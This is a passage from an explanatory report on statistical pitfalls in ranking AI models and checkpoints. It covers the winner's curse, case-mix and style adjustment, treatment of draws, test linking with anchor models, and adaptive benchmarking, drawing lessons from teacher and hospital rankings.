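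Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the effect on 14 AI benchmarks. The main example was SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot. Each entry combines an AI model with the software that lets it act as a coding agent.

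Their correction simulates picking a winner many times. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on those tasks. They then measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, they averaged the excess and multiplied it by √(268 / 500), or 0.73, because a smaller set of tasks gives noisier scores. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when entries are nearly equal, because full-sized draws would preserve too much of the chance gaps between the original scores, as if they were real differences in ability.

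The two leaders had tied at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop was larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues grouped entries whose ranges of plausible ranks overlapped. The size of the top group depends on how cautious the evaluator wants to be. It had 13 members when the ranges covered 80% of each entry's results, and 29 when they covered 99%.

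Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. Corrections were largest on short tests. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which had only 50 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of 81 AI models were in the top group. The top group had more than one entry on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

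To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, chose a winner on one half and tested it on the other. The winner's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. These errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because luck affects scores more when there are fewer tasks. In simulations with known abilities, the correction cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes the average bias but can't account for how lucky a particular winner was.

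The correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks. It does not allow for variation between runs, for AI models that trained on the test questions, or for developers who try many versions and submit the best. It can also overcorrect when the real gaps between AI models are about as large as the noise.

Adding tasks reduces the winner's expected advantage slowly. Under the simplifying assumptions that Xu and colleagues use, halving it takes about four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.45 would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

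## How much do the results depend on the adjustment method?

Longer tests and larger classes reduce the effect of luck, but analysts still have to choose an adjustment method. Two analysts can start from the same answers, make different but defensible choices, and rank the same teachers or AI models differently.

### Controls, tests and scoring rules

*Is a Good Elementary Teacher Always Good?* (Goldhaber, Cowan and Walch, 2012) cites correlations of 0.4 to 0.95 between estimates for the same teachers under different sets of controls. Once a regression includes prior scores, adding more pupil or classroom traits usually changes the ranking little. Comparing teachers only with colleagues at the same school changes it more, because an above-average teacher at an excellent school may then rank below average.

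Even highly correlated estimates rank some teachers differently. If two sets of estimates follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.95, about 82% of the teachers in the bottom fifth of one are also in the bottom fifth of the other, compared with about 38% at a correlation of 0.4.

Changing the test can matter even more. Goldhaber and colleagues cite two studies, including Papay's 2011 comparison of reading tests, in which value-added estimates for the same teachers from different tests correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.6. Some of this disagreement is noise, and some is probably because teachers' strengths vary by topic, as described earlier.

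The scoring rule can change a ranking even when the pupils, questions and answers stay the same. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions* (Gilbert, Soland and Domingue, 2025) scored each of 18 datasets from education trials in ten ways. One score was the share of correct answers. The others came from versions of item response theory that differed, for example, in whether they allowed for lucky guesses and whether they scored the earlier and later tests together.

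On average, a teacher's or school's highest percentile rank was more than 20 points above its lowest, and over half of the teachers and schools fell in different quarters of the ranking depending on the method. These figures overstate the typical disagreement between two methods, because the gap between the highest and lowest of ten ranks grows with the number of methods. About 93% of the variance in ranks came from differences between teachers or schools, and 7% from the scoring method. This implies that two randomly chosen methods would typically disagree by about 9 percentile points. Two of the datasets also had only nine or ten classes, so moving up one place changes a percentile rank by about 10 points.

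The approach that scored both tests together differed most from the rest, because it corrects for measurement error in the prior test. The scoring method also mattered more when pupils had answered only some of the items. Each additional percentage point of missing answers was associated with a 0.39-point wider gap between the highest and lowest ranks. Public tables of AI benchmark scores have many gaps, so the scoring method may matter a lot there too, but a pattern across 18 school datasets is weak evidence for that.

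### Can one difficulty scale fit every AI model?

All these methods give each teacher a single number per subject. Goldhaber and colleagues asked whether teachers who are good at teaching maths are also good at teaching reading. In North Carolina, estimates for the two subjects in the same year correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 after correction for noise in pupils' scores. Events that affect a whole class can raise both estimates at once, so the researchers also compared estimates for one subject with estimates for the other a year later. The corrected correlation was then 0.5 to 0.6, about as high as for a single subject in consecutive years, so a single scale for both subjects describes these teachers fairly well.

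A single ability scale may describe AI models less well. Suppose Model L has an ability of 1 in maths and 0 in coding, Model M has the reverse, and every item has a difficulty of 0.5. L solves 62% of maths items and 38% of coding items, and M does the opposite. On an even mix both score 50%, so on a single scale they have the same ability, and maths and coding items have the same estimated difficulty. If 80% of the items are maths, L scores 57% and M scores 43%. Adjusting for difficulty would not remove this 14-point gap, because the difficulty estimates don't differ between the subjects.

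AI models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so you can tell a good deal about how models rank in one field from how they rank in another. These correlations are Epoch AI's main argument for a one-dimensional index.

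Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what such an index leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive, fairly similar weights to the main benchmarks, as a measure of general capability should.

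The next component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which AI models carry out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest maths problems. The five AI models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar AI models, which may distort the components. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised AI models may get low index values despite being very capable in their own field.

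The four-ability version of the index mentioned earlier also includes groups of people as test-takers. Most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty can fit both. In this version, each benchmark has a separate weight for each ability:

log odds = weight 1 × ability 1 + … + weight 4 × ability 4 − difficulty

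In the model, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The fitted abilities were labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering, which covers older tests. The model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version did.

But the data alone could not determine four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six for each test-taker, and repeated runs initially produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new AI models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently on agentic capabilities. No frontier model had taken the tests that best define legacy question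 answering, so recent AI models' estimated values for that ability come largely from the assumptions.

Researchers still have to make such choices when they have a larger dataset. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This factor correlated with the models' parameter counts, and Kearns concluded that it was mostly a proxy for size.

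Kearns then converted the scores to log odds, allowing for lucky guesses, and added model size as an influence on ability. Three main factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly matched simple listing and parsing, the use of some common sense, and reasoning over several steps.

However, almost the same three factors appeared when Kearns converted the scores to log odds and left size out. The change of scale therefore probably explains most of the move from one factor to three, so the number of abilities an evaluator finds can depend on whether scores are in percentages or log odds. Kearns's preferred version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than an existing method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

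### When adjustment adds bias

Case-mix adjustment assumes that a risk factor has the same effect on risk everywhere. For example, a formula that adds a set amount of risk for each emergency admission assumes that emergency admissions are about equally dangerous at every hospital. In 2007, Nicholl, who led the paper on direct standardisation discussed earlier, called taking this for granted the "constant risk fallacy". This mistake can make an adjusted comparison worse than a raw one.

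*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of two hospitals that treat identical patients equally well. Each admits 7,000 patients, spread evenly over seven levels of additional illness, and 1,500 die at each. One hospital records the illnesses correctly, so its expected deaths are 1,500 and its mortality ratio is 100. The other leaves many illnesses out of its records, which makes its patients look healthier than they are. Its expected deaths therefore fall to 743, and its ratio is 202. The adjustment made one hospital look twice as deadly as the other, although the raw comparison was fair.

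A factor can also distort the results when every record is accurate. Some hospitals admit people with minor injuries as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. The formula assigns emergency patients a high risk of death, so a hospital that admits more mild cases gets too favourable a ratio.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in four English hospitals whose ratios ranged from 88 to 143. They added an interaction term for each combination of hospital and risk factor to test whether the factor predicted death differently at that hospital than in the national formula. They found no such difference for sex or deprivation and only a small one for age, but they did find differences for additional illness and emergency admission. The differences for additional illness faded as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that record-keeping had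 caused them.

The evidence on emergency admissions is less convincing. Being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the formula accounted for. Mohammed and colleagues pointed to emergency patients who went home the same day. These patients made up 10.4% to 20.4% of emergency admissions, and their death rate was 46 per 1,000, compared with 107 per 1,000 for other emergency patients. At those rates, moving from the lowest share to the highest would reduce the average emergency death rate only from about 101 to 95 per 1,000, so same-day patients are unlikely to explain most of the differences.

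Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), whose unit had developed the ratios, made a similar point about the worked example in *Monitoring mortality*. They replied that poor coding certainly affects the results, but that what matters is how much. They called the example extreme and artificial. The example shows that adjustment can create a difference where none exists, but not how often this happens.

Prompts can have the same problem. Suppose Models T and U each receive 500 easy and 500 hard prompts and solve 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Both have a raw score of 70%. U's users put the difficult details in attached files, which the software that labels prompts cannot read, so half of U's hard prompts are labeled "easy." U then appears to have 750 easy prompts and 250 hard ones, and the evaluator expects it to solve 0.9 × 750 + 0.5 × 250 = 800. It solved 700, so its ratio is 0.875,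 while T's is 1. Adjustment creates a false gap here because only U's prompts are mislabeled. In the earlier example of Models G and H, the labels were equally noisy for both models, and adjustment removed part of a false gap.

Mohammed and colleagues suggest treating a risk factor as suspect if its recorded value would change when the same patient went to a different hospital. Age would not change, but the number of recorded illnesses might. The rule also works well for AI evaluation, where an evaluator can ask whether a prompt's label would change if a different AI model or product had received it. The number of messages in a conversation, the tools an agent used and the number of lines it changed all fail this test. A rating of the opening prompt passes only if the rater sees the same information for every AI model.

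The interaction test is harder to interpret. If U's success rate falls less than T's between prompts labelled easy and hard, U's labels may be worse, or U may really be better at hard prompts. An AI evaluator, unlike a hospital, can check which by running both models on the same sample of prompts with the same labels. If the difference disappears, the original labels or prompts probably caused it.

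### Should evaluators adjust for answer length?

Chatbot Arena's ratings had a different problem. Voters there seemed to like long, neatly formatted answers, which may have helped some AI models more than others. In August 2024 the site's makers described a correction called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(Model 1 wins) = logistic(rating 1 − rating 2 + style effect × style difference)

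LMSYS calculated the difference in length as (length 1 − length 2) / (length 1 + length 2) and then rescaled it. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (the short chunks of text that AI models process) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

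Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two AI models have equal ratings, a one-unit advantage in rescaled length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients depend on which other variables are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

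The correction changed some ranks a lot and others not at all. Tied AI models share a rank.

| AI model | No style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

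Four of these AI models shared sixth place before the correction and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first. These models are long out of date, but the changes show that adding a few terms can change a ranking considerably.

It is less clear whether the corrected ranks are better, because an AI model determines the length of its answer but not the difficulty of the prompt. A capable AI model may write more because it explains its reasoning or covers a case that a weaker one misses, and controlling for length then removes some of its real advantage. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

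Suppose one AI model beats another in 60% of votes, so its log odds of winning are 0.405, and its answers are on average one unit longer on the rescaled measure. Style control attributes 0.249 to length, which leaves 0.156, or a win rate of about 54%. The regression gives this result whether the extra text is useful or padding.

The corrected ratings are still worth publishing because, if voters reward length for its own sake, a developer can climb the table by making answers longer without making them more useful. A site that publishes both sets of ratings lets readers choose between an estimate of which AI model's answers people prefer as written and an estimate of which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. The second estimate assumes that the regression has measured the effect of style correctly.

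To separate the effect of padding from that of substance, evaluators could keep an answer's content the same, vary its length and formatting at random, and see how the votes change. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

### What does a draw mean?

Voters on Chatbot Arena can also call a comparison a draw. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two AI models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a draw often reflects the prompt more than the models' relative ability. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak AI model and a strong one will probably both get it right.

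They tested this on three sets of votes, with about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons, of which 30% to 40% were draws. For each of four rating systems, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates, while still predicting them, raised accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Dropping the same number of votes at random did not produce this gain, so having less data does not explain it.

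Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts as on others. The gap between the two competing AI models' ratings hardly predicted draws, except that draws were slightly rarer when the gap was very large.

The Rasch formula shows why counting draws can make a paired comparison depend on task difficulty again. Suppose two AI models have abilities of 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, and voters call a draw whenever both succeed or both fail.

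| Prompt difficulty | Draws | Stronger model's score, counting draws as half a win | Stronger model's score, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| −3 (very easy) | 94% | 51% | 73% |

When draws count as half a win, the stronger model's lead nearly disappears on easy prompts, although its ability has not changed. Ignoring draws removes this effect.

But ignoring draws can make a small practical difference look large. If one AI model wins 30 comparisons, the other wins 10 and 960 are draws, the first wins 75% of the decisive votes, but its net advantage is only 20 comparisons in 1,000. A user with similar prompts would rarely notice the difference. Evaluators who leave draws out of the ratings should therefore also publish the share of draws. The gains in accuracy were also small, so they are better evidence for the argument about what draws mean than for the claim that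 existing rankings are badly wrong.

### How to report the range

An evaluator who tries several adjustment methods can be tempted to report only one. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a review of hospital studies, found only six studies that had recalculated death rates with different adjustment methods. It repeats one writer's remark that shrewd hospitals might try several methods and publish the most favourable result. The review recommends that future studies compare several methods and report how the results change.

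Gilbert and colleagues propose a simple way to include the choice of method in the margin of error. The analyst lists the plausible methods for the intended use, applies them all, and adds the variance between their results to the usual sampling variance:

adjusted standard error = √(standard error² + variance between methods)

Suppose four methods give these leads for Model X over Model Y, each with a standard error of 1.5 points:

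| Adjustment method | X's lead |
|---|---|
| Regression on difficulty labels | 4 points |
| Direct standardisation over ten difficulty strata | 3 points |
| Item response theory, converted to a percentage | 2 points |
| Regression corrected for noise in the labels | 1 point |

An evaluator who reported only the first row would show X leading by 2.7 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. Across all the methods, the average lead is 2.5 points and the variance between methods is 1.67. Including that variance raises the standard error to √(1.5² + 1.67), or about 2.0, so the average lead is about 1.3 standard errors. A fair evaluator would report that X leads by 1 to 4 points depending on the method, and that the data do not clearly separate the two AI models.

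The evaluator should calculate X's lead within each method, as here, because a method that lowers both scores by the same amount does not change the lead. As with the target mix, the evaluator should fix the list of methods before seeing the results, since adding a few unusual methods widens the range and dropping inconvenient ones narrows it.

In the school data, this adjustment widened standard errors by about 10% on average. Gilbert and colleagues call it somewhat ad hoc, because it gives every method equal weight and the two sources of variance overlap. It made little difference in their simulations, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 94.2% of the time and the wider ones 94.7%.

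Results that measure different things should be kept separate. An average of ratings with and without style control would measure neither what people prefer nor what they would prefer if responses were equally long. Scores for different target mixes should also be kept separate, as should maths and coding scores when an AI model is much better at one of them.

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if the methods do not share a flaw. All four methods in the table could use the same difficulty labels. If those labels understate the difficulty of Y's prompts, as they did for Model U, all four methods will favour X, and the adjusted standard error will not reflect this bias.

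## How can checkpoints be compared when the test changes over time?

A developer also needs to know whether its own AI model is improving from month to month, so it tests successive checkpoints. If the test changes between checkpoints, part of any difference in their scores comes from the change in the test.

### New questions and new users

The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming websites and records each one's release date. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains that testers can then use only problems newer than an AI model's training data. This filter keeps out leaked questions, but checkpoints whose training data end at different times get different tests.

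*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that DeepSeek and GPT-4o did worse on problems released after their training data ended. This could be because older problems leaked into the training data or because newer problems are harder. Evaluators can avoid leaked problems by testing a model only on those released after its training data ended, but this works only while new problems keep coming. LiveCodeBench's latest release has 1,055 problems, the last from April 2025, so it has no such problems for models trained on later data.

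The prompts in a live evaluation change even when nobody revises the test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena as measuring usefulness under a changing population of prompts, but does not estimate how fast that population changes. Even a moderate shift could matter. If hard prompts grow from 40% to 60% of the total, the overall score of a checkpoint that solves 90% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones falls from 74% to 66%.

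### Rewards that stay near 50%

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The training procedure may choose problems based on how well the current checkpoint does on them, so the average reward, though it resembles a running test score, may reflect a different mix of problems at each checkpoint.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, had an AI model try each maths problem 16 times. Their training method compares each attempt with the average for that problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts succeed or all fail. In one version, they kept only problems with a success rate between 20% and 80%, and drew more problems until the batch was full.

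Bae and colleagues kept only problems that the AI model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, and its success rate on those problems stayed near 50% throughout training. With the same thresholds, its average on five separate maths benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 29.8%. The batches had become harder as the model improved, since later batches were harder for two fixed checkpoints, one from before this training and one from after.

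Filtering the problems once, before training, avoids this particular drift. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) filters them by the success rates of two other AI models, one weak and one strong. Rewards can then rise as the checkpoint improves, though they may overstate its ability on problems it has not practised.

Some developers may use training rewards to choose which checkpoint to keep. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint on the hardest samples from the training steps just before it, using the model's uncertainty to measure difficulty. Different checkpoints therefore get different problems, so a better checkpoint could score lower because its problems were harder. Bae and colleagues set aside 1,024 problems for validation, which gives every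 checkpoint the same test.

### An unchanged AI model as the anchor

When the questions have to change, an evaluator can link the two versions of the test as described earlier, with one unchanged AI model as the anchor. In this invented example, two checkpoints took different tests:

| | January's items | February's items |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 70% | no result |
| Checkpoint 2 | no result | 70% |
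| Anchor | 60% | 50% |

The anchor's odds of success were 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in January and 1 in February, so February's items are harder by the logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41 on the log-odds scale. Checkpoint 2 had odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 in February. On January's items its odds should be 1.5 times as high, or 3.5, which is a score of about 78%. This is an improvement of about eight points, even though the raw scores are equal.

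With 500 items a month and a correlation of 0.5 between the AI models' results, the 95% interval for this improvement would run from about 3 to 12 points. An error in the link does not affect comparisons within February, but it creates a false jump between January and February on a chart of progress.

If the developer still has checkpoint 1, it can run both checkpoints on February's items and doesn't need the link. An anchor is useful when the old checkpoint is no longer available, or when testing it again would cost too much.

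### When the anchor has seen the questions

Suppose the anchor saw January's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50% on them. Then the two tests are equally hard, so the two checkpoints are equally good, but the adjustment still puts checkpoint 2 eight points ahead. An anchor is more likely to have seen old questions than new ones, so this mistake will usually make progress look faster than it is.

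*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) shows how an evaluator might detect the problem. It reworded coding problems from two LiveCodeBench releases without changing the tasks. Rewording lowered Claude's scores on the older release but left them about the same on the newer one, which suggests that Claude partly remembered the older problems' wording. An evaluator could reword January's questions in the same way, or choose an anchor whose training data end before January.

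Using several anchors makes a bad one easier to spot. If four anchors score the same in both months and a fifth falls from 60% to 50%, the average shift is 0.08 logits. This reduces Checkpoint 2's false gain from 8 points to 1.7, and the median shift is zero. But AI models often learn from the same public web pages, so all five anchors may have seen the same questions. In a simulation of anchor prompts across languages, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) treats shifts that all go in one direction as the worst case because they do not cancel out.

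### How many anchors does a link need?

A single anchor can show that a new test is harder, but not that it spreads AI models further apart. METR revised its time-horizon test from version 1.0 to 1.1, and Costa compared seven AI models' results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of new results on old ones was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one AI model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Costa treated the old results as exact, but random errors in them would normally make the slope too small, so they are unlikely to explain why it exceeds 1.

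Suppose, in the example, that such a stretch makes differences in log odds 1.2 times as large on February's items as on January's. Checkpoint 2's lead of 0.85 over the anchor in February would then correspond to a lead of only 0.71 on January's items, and its January score would be about 75% instead of 78%.

Measuring the stretch requires anchors of different ability, preferably many of them. Costa calculated that six or seven shared AI models are enough to reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models, if their results were as noisy and as widely spread. Fewer would be needed if the anchors were spread over a wider range.

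Uncertainty also accumulates when tests form a chain, since a comparison between January and June may depend on five links. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) first drops anchor items whose estimates have not settled. It then calculates the link separately for each plausible set of item difficulties, so that later comparisons include the uncertainty about the link.

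### Keeping some questions fixed

Shared questions can serve the same purpose as shared AI models. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues keep a set of anchor questions from each benchmark and never re-estimate their difficulty. They place each new benchmark's questions on the existing scale, so old scores do not change. In the Epoch index, a refit can change old scores.

In tests on about 400 AI models, 100 anchor questions per dataset predicted scores on the full datasets to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On a collection of six benchmarks, the predicted ranking correlated at 0.94 with the full ranking, compared with 0.91 for a simple average over 100 random questions. The method needed about 100 reference AI models to become reliable on that collection.

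AI models may train on fixed anchor questions, which is a weakness of using them. Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, so their results do not show what happens when anchor questions leak. An evaluator could keep the questions secret, but would then have to trust everyone who runs the test.

### Fluid Benchmarking

An evaluator can also change the questions on purpose. Early in training, a checkpoint fails nearly all hard questions, and late in training it solves nearly all easy ones, so neither result helps much in estimating its exact ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduced Fluid Benchmarking in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. The method gives each checkpoint questions near its level, as some computerised school tests do for pupils.

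The method first fits the two-parameter form of item response theory to the results of other AI models, which gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination. Every checkpoint starts with the same question. After each answer, the method re-estimates the checkpoint's ability and picks the unused question with the most information about it:

information = discrimination² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

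For a checkpoint with an ability of 0, a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 has an information value of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the difficulty is 3, the chance of success is 4.7% and the information value falls to 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Fifty questions with a difficulty of 0 therefore give a standard error of 0.28, while fifty with a difficulty of 3 give 0.67.

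Like the filter in reinforcement learning, this procedure tends to select questions that the checkpoint solves about half the time, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of progress. Ability estimates can still be compared across checkpoints because the evaluator knows how difficult each question is.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six open AI models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. They evaluated 61 to 94 checkpoints from each training run on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They estimated the questions' difficulty using 102 other AI models. Their measure of variance adds up the rises and falls between successive checkpoints and divides by the net change over the run, so a steadily rising curve scores about 1. To measure validity, they used the results on one benchmark to predict an AI model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and counted how many places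 the prediction was off. Lower is better on both measures.

| Measure and number of questions | Random questions, share correct | Random questions, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variance, 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Variance, 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Rank error, 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
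| Rank error, 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement in validity comes from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, and most of the reduction in variance comes from how the questions are chosen. With 500 questions, the advantage in validity nearly disappears. Fluid Benchmarking also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in the sets it selected.

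The average figures for variance probably exaggerate the usual benefit of Fluid Benchmarking. More questions should reduce noise, but variance was 23.8 with every question in the benchmarks and 10.2 with 500 random ones. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change, which makes it very large for a run that barely improved. With 100 questions, Fluid Benchmarking reduced variance from 49.7 to 6.3 on MMLU but only from 3.8 to 2.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still reduced variance on all six benchmarks.

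Using one scale for several benchmarks can also hide a decline on one of them. The AI model Amber became less truthful during training, and its score on the benchmark TruthfulQA fell. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave more weight to questions that followed the general trend. They therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark.

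Checkpoints are also hard to compare when one is better than all the AI models used to estimate difficulty. Questions that none of those models solved all get about the same maximum difficulty, even if some are harder than others. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this by generating new questions when an AI model falls outside the range of a fixed anchor set.

Other recent work extends the approach to more kinds of data. *Item Response Scaling Laws* fits ability and difficulty to 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. It can use the probability that a checkpoint assigns to an answer, which carries more information than whether the answer was right. *DualEval* (2026) puts benchmark questions and prompts from Arena users on a common scale for coding, maths and specialist knowledge. It has no benchmark questions to anchor the scale for everyday requests, so a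 change in users' prompts would be harder to correct for there.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints are hard to separate

Two checkpoints saved a few hours apart may differ by less than a point. Suppose the true difference is half a point, both solve about 70% of the items, and their item results correlate at 0.8. Even if both answer the same items, the evaluator needs about 13,000 of them for that difference to equal two standard errors. Putting scores from January's and February's tests on a common scale would add an error far larger than the difference, so the evaluator should always give neighbouring checkpoints the same test.

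Adding test items does not remove the noise from training. Each training step changes the AI model slightly, so its score can go up and down without any lasting change in ability. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the science test ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of AI models with a billion parameters. They also trained 20 such AI models, changing only the random starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these runs also tended to vary more between the final checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore roughly estimate training noise from the final checkpoints of one run, without repeating the run.

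Averaging over several checkpoints reduces this noise, as in the earlier comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. On the average of 30 benchmarks, the predictions were right 68.9% of the time with final checkpoints and 71.3% with averages over several. Scoring models by the probability they gave the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, often helped more, especially in maths and coding, where small models rarely get the whole answer right.

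A developer could also choose less noisy benchmarks. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) did this for a small Hindi AI model by keeping benchmarks whose scores rose smoothly during training. That is reasonable for tracking general progress, but a developer who kept only benchmarks that rise would miss a decline in truthfulness like Amber's.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also introduces the winner's curse described earlier. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs on small datasets. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points. They split the test items in half, picked the best checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the final one on the half used to choose it, but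 only 0.05 points higher on the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Choosing a checkpoint with a separate validation set didn't clearly beat keeping the final one either. In 60 runs on maths problems, raising the number of validation examples from 32 to about 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points, but left it only 0.01 points ahead of the final checkpoint. Choosing by validation loss, a common alternative based on the probability the AI model assigns to the reference answers, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. These runs were short, so choosing may help more when an AI model deteriorates late in a long run.

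A developer who chooses among checkpoints should use one set of items to pick the checkpoint and another to report its score. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on training AI models to understand implied meaning, does this. It grades every checkpoint on the same fixed examples, excluding any that also appear in the training data, and reports the selected checkpoint's results on separate benchmarks. The checkpoint may still have been selected by luck, but that luck does not raise its reported score.

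## What happens when rewards and penalties depend on adjusted scores?

When pay, jobs or sales depend on a ranking, the people and companies being ranked may have a reason to want a misleading score, unlike a developer choosing among its own checkpoints. Many US school districts tied such rewards and penalties to value-added estimates from around 2010. The results have included both gains for pupils and lawsuits.

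### The statisticians' warning

In an April 2014 statement on value-added models, the American Statistical Association asked analysts to publish a measure of precision with every estimate and to explain their assumptions. It said that the models' limitations matter particularly when the stakes are high. It cautioned that the models typically measure correlation rather than causation, because a teacher's estimate can reflect influences that the regression leaves out. It also noted that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores to teachers.

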